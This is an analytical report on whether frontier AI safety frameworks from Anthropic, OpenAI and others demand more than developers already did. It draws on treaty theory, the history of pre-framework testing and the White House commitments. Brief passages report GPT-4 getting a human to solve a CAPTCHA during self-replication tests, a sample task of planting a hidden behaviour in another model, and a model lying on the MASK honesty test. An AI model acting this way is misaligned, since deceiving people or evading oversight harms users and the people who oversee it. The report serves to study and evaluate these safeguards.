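# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks go beyond developers' existing practice

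## What safety frameworks ask for, and what counts as going beyond existing practice

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a company that builds highly capable AI models explains how it will test them for severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Nearly every framework covers AI help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks, and about half cover AI systems that could automate and speed up AI research.

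The idea of a safety framework took shape in 2023 at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR proposed that a developer state which capabilities its current protections could handle, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improved. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with a beta version on 18 December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twelve developers had published one as of December 2025, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still counted twelve the following September. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety,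 lists Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral among the companies without a full framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral and Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu AI) as companies that made the Seoul promise and had not yet kept it.

A company can use a safety framework to write down what it already does or to commit to something more demanding. To tell which it has done, readers need to know how the framework works and what to compare it with.

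### How a framework works

The central part of a safety framework is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Anthropic's nearest equivalent in 2025 was the point at which a model could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a biological or chemical weapon and use it.

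Developers run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open set of biology questions. Testers can miss a capability if they do not try hard enough to draw it out. By METR's count, seven of the twelve developers therefore also committed to testing in a way that does not underestimate the model.

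A model past the threshold needs safeguards. Some are security controls, which keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's protections. Other safeguards govern use of the model through the developer's service. They include classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and limits on who gets access.

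Frameworks seldom specify exactly how much protection is enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the larger developers, describes a further test after the capability threshold, which is a judgement on whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough to deploy the model or continue training it. OpenAI calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon for ones that "appropriately mitigate" it. This affects any attempt to measure how far a framework reaches, because the developer doesn't decide how much protection such wording requires until it applies the framework.

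If the safeguards are not ready, the developer should hold the model back. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model that reaches High needs robust safeguards before the company deploys it. A model that reaches Critical, the higher threshold, needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. This wording may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had some deployment safeguards, but only nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The Future of Life Institute found that, by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

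### Three baselines

How far a requirement goes beyond a developer's practice depends on which practice it is compared with. *Existing practice* is what the developer was already doing when it adopted the framework or the provision. *Planned practice* is what it already intended to do by the time the requirement would apply. *Counterfactual practice* is what it would have done without the framework, which nobody can observe directly.

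A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a developer can rank its safeguards against misuse on a scale from 1 to 5. Its safeguards are now at level 2, and it plans level 4 for its next model, which will be more dangerous. Its framework requires level 5. Suppose also that the developer would have tested the new model anyway, and that the results would have alarmed its managers enough to move to level 5 even if no policy required it.

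| Baseline | Level of safeguards | How far the requirement (level 5) exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 2 | 3 levels |
| Planned practice | 4 | 1 level |
| Counterfactual practice | 5 | 0 levels |

Supporters and critics of the framework could both be right, because it calls for far more than the company does now but has not changed what the company does.

Companies sometimes drop their plans, so comparing a requirement with counterfactual practice can also weaken the critic's case. Suppose instead that a rival had released a competing model in the meantime and that the developer, with no framework, would have rushed its own out at level 3. The requirement is then two levels above counterfactual practice, although it is only one above the plan.

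Plans can also mislead if the engineers wrote level 4 into theirs because they knew a framework was coming. Part of the framework's effect is then already in the baseline, and the one-level gap understates that effect. A single number for each baseline also leaves out timing. Suppose a developer would reach level 5 by release with the framework, but four months after release without it. A measurement at the end of the year would show no effect, even though the framework kept a less protected model off the market for four months.

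### Depth of commitment

Political scientists faced the same problem with treaties. By the mid-1990s, one group of scholars had found that states generally keep their international agreements with little enforcement, and took this as good news for future cooperation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that finding but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. They argued that most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway, so states gain little by cheating and little enforcement is needed.

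They illustrate this with a school board member who has cut the music budget. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a rival district that kept its funding, counts the mistakes, and finds about equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, so she can learn very little from her count until she knows how hard the music was.

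The depth of a treaty is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For a safety framework, depth is the distance between what it requires and what the developer would have done without it (counterfactual practice, the zero point in the last row of the table). Downs and colleagues recognised that a trustworthy estimate of the counterfactual is often missing, and suggested two substitutes, which they admitted were crude. A researcher can use the status quo on the day of signing, which for a framework means existing practice, or project forward the trend of the preceding years. A projected trend resembles planned practice, but is based on what the party did rather than what it meant to do. Projecting a trend may work tolerably for tariffs, but it is harder for a company whose models, and the dangers they pose, are new each year.

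The second part of their argument concerns what it takes to sustain a deep agreement. In their model, two states agree to cut their tariffs from 100 percent. If one cheats, the other can punish it by abandoning the agreement for a time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5 percent holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment. With the values they chose, the deepest cut that even endless punishment can sustain is about 37 percent.

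A safety framework is a weaker arrangement than a treaty. The company makes the promise largely on its own, can rewrite the text, and has no treaty partner to retaliate if it breaks the promise. It does face pressure from staff, customers and, more recently, regulators. Still, if the reasoning about treaties applies here, the deepest provisions are the least likely to last, because they are the most burdensome to keep.

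Depth is easy to confuse with other qualities that people want in a framework, especially compliance. A developer that promises to test every model before release, when it was already doing so, can comply perfectly with a commitment that has no depth. A developer can also break a commitment that does have depth. If it would have stopped at level 3 safeguards but promised level 5 and delivered level 4, it has broken its promise, but its safeguards are still one level higher than they would have been.

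Even compliance with a framework is hard to establish. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Developers also revise their frameworks. Zhu tracked individual commitments across twelve revisions at seven developers. Of 306 material changes to commitments already in a framework, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Meta, for example, replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at its high risk level, so full compliance with the new text requires less than full compliance with the old text did.

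Whether a commitment is legally binding is separate from whether it goes beyond existing practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary in early 2026. Since January of that year, however, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. They must describe their thresholds, but the law leaves much of the choice of thresholds to them. Such a law can make a commitment enforceable without making it more demanding, and a voluntary commitment can still require developers to do much more than they already do.

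Depth also doesn't settle whether the safeguards would make AI safe. Level 5 could go far beyond anything the developer would have done unprompted and still fail against a determined attacker. Assessments of quality address safety more directly, and the frameworks score poorly on them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score only 54 percent on the scale that Stelling and colleagues used, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave no company's framework more than a B-. Neither result shows how much the frameworks changed companies' conduct, because a careless company may have changed a good deal under a badly written framework, and a well-written one may describe what a careful company was already doing.

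### When a provision applies

Most frameworks contain provisions that take effect at different times, so no single baseline suits them all. Some apply from the day of adoption, such as a duty to test current models or a minimum security standard for all of them. Existing practice is a reasonable baseline for these provisions because the company either did these things already or had to start, although it may have been about to start anyway.

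Other provisions require stronger safeguards only once a model passes a threshold. No model met the Critical threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 framework for more than sixteen months. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met it in cybersecurity. A provision like this easily looks like an advance on existing practice, because hardly any company will already have built safeguards for a capability that no model yet has. Planned and counterfactual practice are better comparisons, but once a model reaches the threshold, it is hard to tell what the developer would have done without the framework, because worrying test results might have led it to act anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.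 A threshold provision requires this response, but a worried company with no framework might have responded the same way.

Such a provision can also affect a developer long before any model reaches the threshold. A developer that knows it will need level 5 before it can release its next model has a reason to start working toward it now. That early work may be the framework's main contribution, even if the final test results would have led the developer to adopt level 5 anyway.

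Some threshold provisions include a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards, or proceed despite a risk, because rivals do not apply comparable safeguards. Supporters argue that a fixed standard could put the company that keeps it at a disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which each developer measures its own model against an environment that others have already made riskier. The clause also reduces a framework's depth. Pressure from rivals is one of the most likely reasons for a developer without a framework to cut its safeguards, so the clause removes the commitment in the circumstances where it would have made the most difference.

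Finally, procedural duties concern what a developer must write, show or submit for review. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has provided for a risk report every three to six months. Microsoft committed to discussing improvements to its framework every six months, and later changed that to every twelve. Such a duty may be entirely new even if the company's safeguards stay the same. It is fairly easy to check, because anyone can look up whether a report exists and whether the company published such reports before. Its influence on safeguards is indirect. Managers who must defend a decision in public may decide more cautiously, but outsiders see only the decision and the report, not how the duty affected the decision. Procedural duties can also disappear without much notice. In 2023 OpenAI promised to keep enabling external research and government access to its models. Zhu found that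 only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remained in the 2025 version, and OpenAI left the change out of its twelve-item change log.

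## What developers did before the first framework, and what it added

Developers had been testing language models for dangerous uses, and occasionally holding back their release, for more than four years before Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Their documents from that period are the best record of existing practice, though they cover only what the companies chose to disclose.

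### Practice from 2019 to mid-2023

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in four stages during 2019. The February version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI was worried about misuse, and the intervals gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models got larger.

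The company also gave four research institutions access to the unreleased model. Cornell University studied how readily people believe generated text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin on detection. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said the company still planned to release the largest version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan.

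Neither study's findings stopped OpenAI from releasing the largest GPT-2 model. Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But people in Cornell's survey gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, that small difference made the company more inclined to go ahead, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had restricted the model for nine months with no framework in force, but it had never specified what finding would have made it wait longer.

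Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had outside experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of early versions, a practice called red-teaming. The company thanked 41 of these testers by name in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and said they had informed its risk assessments.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself, which would mean getting money, renting servers and setting up new copies. ARC concluded that it could not. The model made things up, and its complex plans tended to go wrong. It did get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. This was widely reported, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the testers had given GPT-4 a great deal of help. ARC also evaluated Anthropic's Claude, according to METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). The ARC team that ran the tests,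 ARC Evals, later became METR. By August 2023 it had public partnerships with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so outside testing for autonomy had begun before any framework called for it.

According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company had given selected safety researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it sold the model commercially. In the first half of 2023, it ran a larger project on biological weapons. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing a model through a secure interface, without the monitoring that applied to the public version. They found that it could sometimes produce expert-level knowledge useful for causing harm, though not often in most areas. Anthropic thought the added danger was probably small but growing fast, and could become serious within two to three years.

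The project also led Anthropic to change its product. Anthropic found that classifier-based filters made it harder for an attacker to collect the chain of accurate information they would need. It had already deployed these filters on its public model when it published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that July. It had also published a model card for Claude 2, a document covering the model's capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses.

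### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items. The companies promised to:

- red-team their models, using both staff and outside experts;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
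- protect unreleased model weights;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- research harms to society, such as discrimination;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of this is quite specific. The red-teaming was to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, and a model's capacity to copy itself. To protect the weights, companies were to give access only to staff whose jobs required it, set up a programme to detect insider threats, and work with the weights in a secure environment. The public reports were to include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.

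However, the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2. They also did not specify what a company should do about a bad test result. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the companies had not explained how red-teaming would inform deployment decisions, or even whether senior managers had to see the results first. Another article from the time, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, suggested that the companies might already be doing most of what they had promised.

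Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed up to the voluntary commitments on 12 September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Anthropic published its policy a week later.

### Anthropic's policy, provision by provision

Anthropic organised the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. It modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. Each level had containment measures,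 mostly security for the weights, and deployment measures, which governed use of the model.

The table compares the main provisions with what Anthropic had already done or promised. "July" refers to the White House commitments.

| Provision in version 1.0 | Already practised or promised | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards for significant new models | Practised for Claude 2; promised in July for models beyond the frontier | Applies to models that do not advance the frontier |
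| Usage policy, channels for reporting harm, refusal training, misuse classifier | Practised: all were in use for Claude | Filtering of customers' data if Anthropic offers automated fine-tuning |
| ASL-2 security: restricted access to weights, insider threat programme, secure storage | Promised in July in nearly the same words | Applies to existing models; adds measures such as reviews of suppliers' security |
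| Safety terms for distribution partners | Practised in part: partners already used a misuse classifier | Contracts must bind partners to the same or similar safeguards |
| Testing for ASL-3 warning signs | Practised in biology and, with ARC, for autonomy; red-teaming promised in July | A fixed schedule, and a required response to the results |
| ASL-3 security | In preparation, with some measures started | A standard that Anthropic must meet before training an ASL-3 model |
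| ASL-3 deployment measures | Red-teaming and classifiers practised in simpler forms | Anthropic may deploy the model only if it passes expert red-teaming |
| Pausing training or delaying deployment when safeguards are not ready | Not among the July promises | The whole commitment, including financial plans for a pause |
| Defining ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models | Not among the July promises | The whole duty |
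| Publishing evaluation results | Promised in July; practised in outline for biology | Little, since it applies "where possible" |
| Board approval of changes, a responsible officer, quarterly internal reports | Anthropic already had a board and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board must consult | Specific duties to oversee the policy |

Anthropic was open about how little ASL-2 changed. It labelled the level "Our current safety level" and noted that the deployment measures overlapped substantially with the White House commitments. When it launched the policy, it described the ASL-2 measures as its current standards and told customers that their current uses of Claude would not be affected. Most of ASL-2 therefore codified existing practice and added little or no depth. The exceptions in the table are modest, although extending the security promise to Claude 2 closed a gap in the July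 text.

The testing provisions added more, because they set a timetable. Anthropic committed to testing for ASL-3 capabilities every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would take to train a model of the same capability if training techniques had not improved. Anthropic had already planned to do more testing. In July it had announced that it was scaling up its biological red-teaming and wanted to repeat some experiments on future models, and it described the new biological evaluations as a more systematic version of that work.

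The fourfold interval was meant to catch a model before it became dangerous. Anthropic aimed to make its tests trigger early, leaving a sixfold buffer in effective compute before the dangerous level. If that level were 60 units, the tests would trigger at 10. A model just below the trigger, at 9.9 units, would next be tested at 39.6, and would trigger the tests while still about a third below the dangerous level. This calculation depends on capabilities rising fairly predictably with compute, and on testers drawing out most of what the model can do. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet determine the true upper limit of a model's capabilities.

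Anthropic had a rough trigger for autonomy. A model would reach it by completing at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A task counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The five sample tasks included adding a feature to an open-source program and planting a hidden behaviour in another language model. Anthropic called them placeholders and expected to change them. It had not yet published any trigger for biological weapons, where it expected danger sooner. An outsider could check whether Anthropic had committed to a testing schedule, but could not check how dangerous a model would have to be before the tests had consequences.

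Those consequences were the largest departure from earlier promises. If a model triggered the tests and ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic could switch it on and continue training. If it was not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and work out how dangerous the model was. From there the policy allowed for several outcomes:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a new one, update the policy and resume.
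- If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait for the security measures.
- If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior managers would consider deleting them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from that autumn, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. How much the commitment constrained Anthropic depended on its own reading of the evidence, because the company would decide whether a test had been too cautious. The policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. However, Anthropic would not count other companies' dangerous models as part of the background when judging how much a model added to existing risk.

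The ASL-3 safeguards show the same shift from doing something to meeting a standard. Under the White House commitments, companies agreed to perform red-teaming. For ASL-3, world-class experts had to red-team the model with its protections running and fail to get information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per subject. Its security standard was that attackers other than states would be unlikely to steal the model, and that states could do so only at great expense. Anthropic had to meet that standard before training an ASL-3 model, even if it never released the model.

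Anthropic expected these to be "difficult, binding constraints" that could become relevant within a year or two. None was fully in place in September 2023, so they went well beyond existing practice. It is less clear how far they went beyond what Anthropic already planned. Anthropic wrote that it was "currently preparing" the ASL-3 measures, had already begun on the security ones, and had introduced some internal restrictions on information. The policy may have recorded work already under way, or Anthropic, which had been drafting the policy with advice from ARC Evals, may have started the work because it knew what the policy would require. The documents do not show which came first, or whether Anthropic would have paused without a policy, as OpenAI did with the release of GPT-2. Anthropic first applied the deployment measures in 2025, and later retreated from the security requirements and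 the pledge to pause.

The duty to define ASL-4 is easier to assess. It was a new promise, since the July commitments did not require companies to write rules for models two levels ahead, and Anthropic had only speculative ideas about ASL-4 in 2023. It was also tied to a specific event, the training of the first ASL-3 model. However, it would produce a document whose safeguards could be strong or weak.

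### OpenAI's beta framework

OpenAI published its own framework three months later. In an October 2023 update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) had already described its progress on the White House commitments and the framework it was developing. *Aleksander Madry statement*, a submission to the US Senate by OpenAI's Aleksander Madry, described the framework and the team that would run it as still being built. Both documents are evidence of what OpenAI planned to do, but the plan was the framework itself, so they are little evidence of what OpenAI would have done without one.

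OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) separated existing practices from new ones fairly clearly. It listed system cards (OpenAI's version of model cards), red-teaming, refusals and monitoring for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's protections) among the "extensive safety processes" the company already had. It then added three rules, called safety baselines, that used a scale of low, medium, high and critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy.

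Under the new rules, OpenAI would harden its security against theft of a model by the time the model reached high risk before mitigations. It would deploy a model only if mitigations brought the risk down to medium or below. If a model reached critical risk, OpenAI would limit further development to making it safer until mitigations had brought the risk down to high. The White House commitments did not link test results to decisions in this way, the gap Ee and O'Brien had pointed out.

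OpenAI also promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic's, and to test versions that it had deliberately fine-tuned for misuse. It created a Safety Advisory Group to review monthly reports and arrange safety drills, recommended at least once a year. The group could only advise, so OpenAI's leadership could decide without it, although the board could reverse the decision. Independent auditors would check the evaluations, but the group or OpenAI's leadership would decide how often. OpenAI said it would "continue" to give researchers and governments outside access, so that pledge codified an existing practice.

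It is less clear how much of this was operating on the day of publication. OpenAI's scorecard of risk levels was a template, with "X%" in place of results. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that OpenAI was "adopting" a framework whose evaluations were all illustrative, and that it was unclear what the company was actually doing. The beta framework set out new decision rules before OpenAI had published the measurements those rules depended on.

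### Whether companies kept the White House promises

For several of Anthropic's provisions, some or all of the evidence that they were not new is that the company had promised the same thing in July. Such promises are good evidence of existing practice only if companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public proof that they had, covering all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

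The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the commitments themselves. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for relevant staff. A company scored a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the full team discussed the rest.

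The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each had 67 percent, and Apple came last with 13. Averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
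| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for having nothing to label. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent. Weight security has two figures because Wang and colleagues gave Palantir 0 percent in their text and 100 percent in their table. The average across companies is 17 percent with the first score and 23 percent with the second, which is the lowest of the eight commitments in either case.

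Ten companies scored zero on weight security by either count. Some of them hardly develop models of their own, so the promise barely applied to them. Others may have had good security and kept quiet about it, since the commitments did not require them to publish details and a full account could help an attacker. A zero therefore means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which is weaker than finding that the company broke its promise. Red-teaming is much less secret, though, and six companies scored zero on that too.

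High scores also need careful interpretation, because a company could in principle earn points for things it was already doing. The researchers' automated search looked for actions since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better match for the first group's business practices. If so, the gap reflects which companies signed first more than the effect of signing. The researchers recommended that companies report on each commitment after six months, in part to show whether they had acted differently than they might have otherwise. No such reports were required in 2023.

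An earlier promise does not prove that a developer was already keeping it, so a framework provision that repeats the promise may still require new work. In July 2023, for example, Anthropic promised in the White House commitments to limit access to model weights to staff whose jobs required it. In September it repeated the promise in its policy under ASL-2, the level it described as its current standard. When Wang and colleagues checked the public evidence up to the end of 2024, they credited Anthropic with security practices and an insider threat programme, but not with limiting access to the weights. Anthropic may well have had such limits all along, in which case the provision codified existing practice. If it did not, the provision required more than the company was doing.

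## The charge that frameworks write down the status quo

Most of the ASL-2 measures in Anthropic's first policy were things the company already did or had already promised. Some critics go much further and suggest that safety frameworks never make developers do anything new. Their case amounts to the following argument:

1. The measures that a framework requires today are ones the developer already uses.
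2. The developer leaves the measures for more dangerous models vague, undefined or for later.
3. If a stricter requirement did start to bind, a competitor clause would let the developer lower it towards whatever its rivals do.
4. Therefore the developer never has to do anything it would not have done anyway.

Different critics supplied the four steps, mostly in late 2023. None put all four together, and some would not accept the conclusion. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz came close to that conclusion when he reviewed the policies that companies had submitted to the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. He thought most of Google DeepMind's policies did not "commit anyone to anything they wouldn't have already gotten blamed for not doing". But he was writing before DeepMind published its framework the following May, and he credited Anthropic's policy with many non-trivial commitments, especially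 on security.

### The separate charge of inadequacy

Much of the criticism concerns a different question, whether frameworks are adequate to the risk. Siméon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, argued in 2023 that the new policies lacked basic parts of risk management. A nuclear regulator sets an acceptable probability of an accident and makes the operator show that the plant is below it. Anthropic had written only that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that it matters a great deal whether "unlikely" means one chance in ten or one in a thousand. When he asked forecasters and safety researchers how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year, some gave answers above 1 percent.

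In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) made a similar case against the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be disastrous, published their review, though they wrote it in their own names. They found that none of the five said how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards. They also objected that companies treat test results as the limit of what a model can do, even though a test can only show that a model is at least that capable.

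Evidence that frameworks are inadequate does little to support the charge that they record the status quo, because an inadequate framework could still have changed a company's conduct a great deal. Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the thinking behind such policies, thought a very good policy could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He also thought the remaining risk would be large, and that people could reasonably object to calling a 1 percent chance of extinction "responsible". Campos drew the same distinction. He wanted companies to state that their voluntary commitments help to improve safety but that they cannot show the commitments are sufficient.

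### Measures already in use

Critics are mostly right that the measures that apply today describe what developers were already doing. Collman and colleagues described ASL-2 as the baseline Anthropic was already applying to its models, and Anthropic had said much the same in 2023.

The overlap follows from how the frameworks are designed. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy as starting from the level of capability that a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures. A company that believes its current models are safe enough will naturally list its current safeguards as the standard for them. The lowest level therefore looks like existing practice, and any effect on safeguards has to come from other parts of the framework.

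Anthropic's first policy imposed some new duties that applied at once, such as the testing schedule and the promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Mowshowitz singled out the financial promise as costly and saw signs that Anthropic had begun to act on it. Anthropic had removed the promise by March 2025. Collman and colleagues noticed the deletion and found that no other company in their review had ever made such a promise. The premise that frameworks write down existing practice therefore became truer of Anthropic's policy over time.

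Defenders also reply that writing down existing practice makes it easier to see when a company retreats from it. METR wanted policies that would let outsiders verify whether a developer was keeping its commitments. Collman and colleagues could point to the missing financial promise only because Anthropic had once published it, and Zhu could count 230 weakened, removed or relocated commitments for the same reason.

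This affects transparency, but it affects safeguards only if the prospect of exposure stops a company from cutting them. Zhu's count gives some reason to doubt that it does, because companies often weakened their texts even though anyone could compare the versions. But the count is weak evidence about conduct, because a company can weaken its text without weakening its practice, and vice versa.

### Measures left vague or for later

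Mowshowitz compared parts of Anthropic's first policy, including the promise to define ASL-4 later, to IOUs. He wanted at least a provisional definition straight away, partly because he expected models to pass through that level quickly. At the start of 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) noted that Anthropic had still not added ASL-4 requirements to its policy. By the time of Collman and colleagues' review, Anthropic had published preliminary sketches.

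Some commitments hardly constrained the developer because they left it so much discretion. Google DeepMind wrote that if its safeguards might not be sufficient, its response "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. This wording allows a company to do whatever it would have done without the commitment, whether that was pausing or carrying on. The commitment therefore scores close to zero on the measure of depth, and Collman and colleagues called it "alarmingly toothless".

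Collman and colleagues also found OpenAI's 2023 commitment to halt development "effectively toothless", although this case is less clear. The commitment still allowed work that made a critical-risk model safer, and they noted that OpenAI had described reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, as its main approach to alignment. They could not tell which training methods the rule would exclude if that counted as safety work. A company could still have read the rule strictly. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025.

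Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, defended the gaps as deliberate. He argued that companies and governments are much more willing to give up future value than present value, so they will more readily agree to strict rules for models that do not exist yet. Hubinger also wanted policies to explicitly leave the safety tests for the most dangerous models undefined, because nobody yet knew how to test whether developers understood such a model well enough. He expected any test written in 2023 to be easy to game.

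That is a good reason for waiting, but it doesn't show that the eventual rule will change anything. It may even make the rule less likely to survive, since a company that agreed because the burden was far off will reconsider when it gets close. Downs and colleagues would expect trouble at that point.

Vague wording also lets the developer decide what it promised. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI classified the model as High in cybersecurity. Critics took this to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, did not find the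 wording ambiguous. No independent body could rule on the matter before release.

A precise rule can fail in the same way. In August 2025 xAI set a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. Gallagher treats the case as a company ignoring its own rules, but the limit may have led xAI to make the second model more honest. That model may also have come in just under the limit by chance.

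### Specific requirements that did not yet apply

The status quo argument does not account for requirements that a company has specified but not yet met. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was one such requirement in 2023, and it led to one of the most useful exchanges in the early debate.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of that debate took place, said the security measures were a checklist of things Anthropic was planning to do and could implement whenever it liked. He could not imagine Anthropic wanting to continue scaling and being unable to. A defender of the policy replied that Anthropic had to finish the security work before it had an ASL-3 model, so if the model was ready first, training would have to wait. The defender conceded that this was a fairly weak commitment to pause, and the two agreed to set up a prediction market on whether it would ever cause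 a pause.

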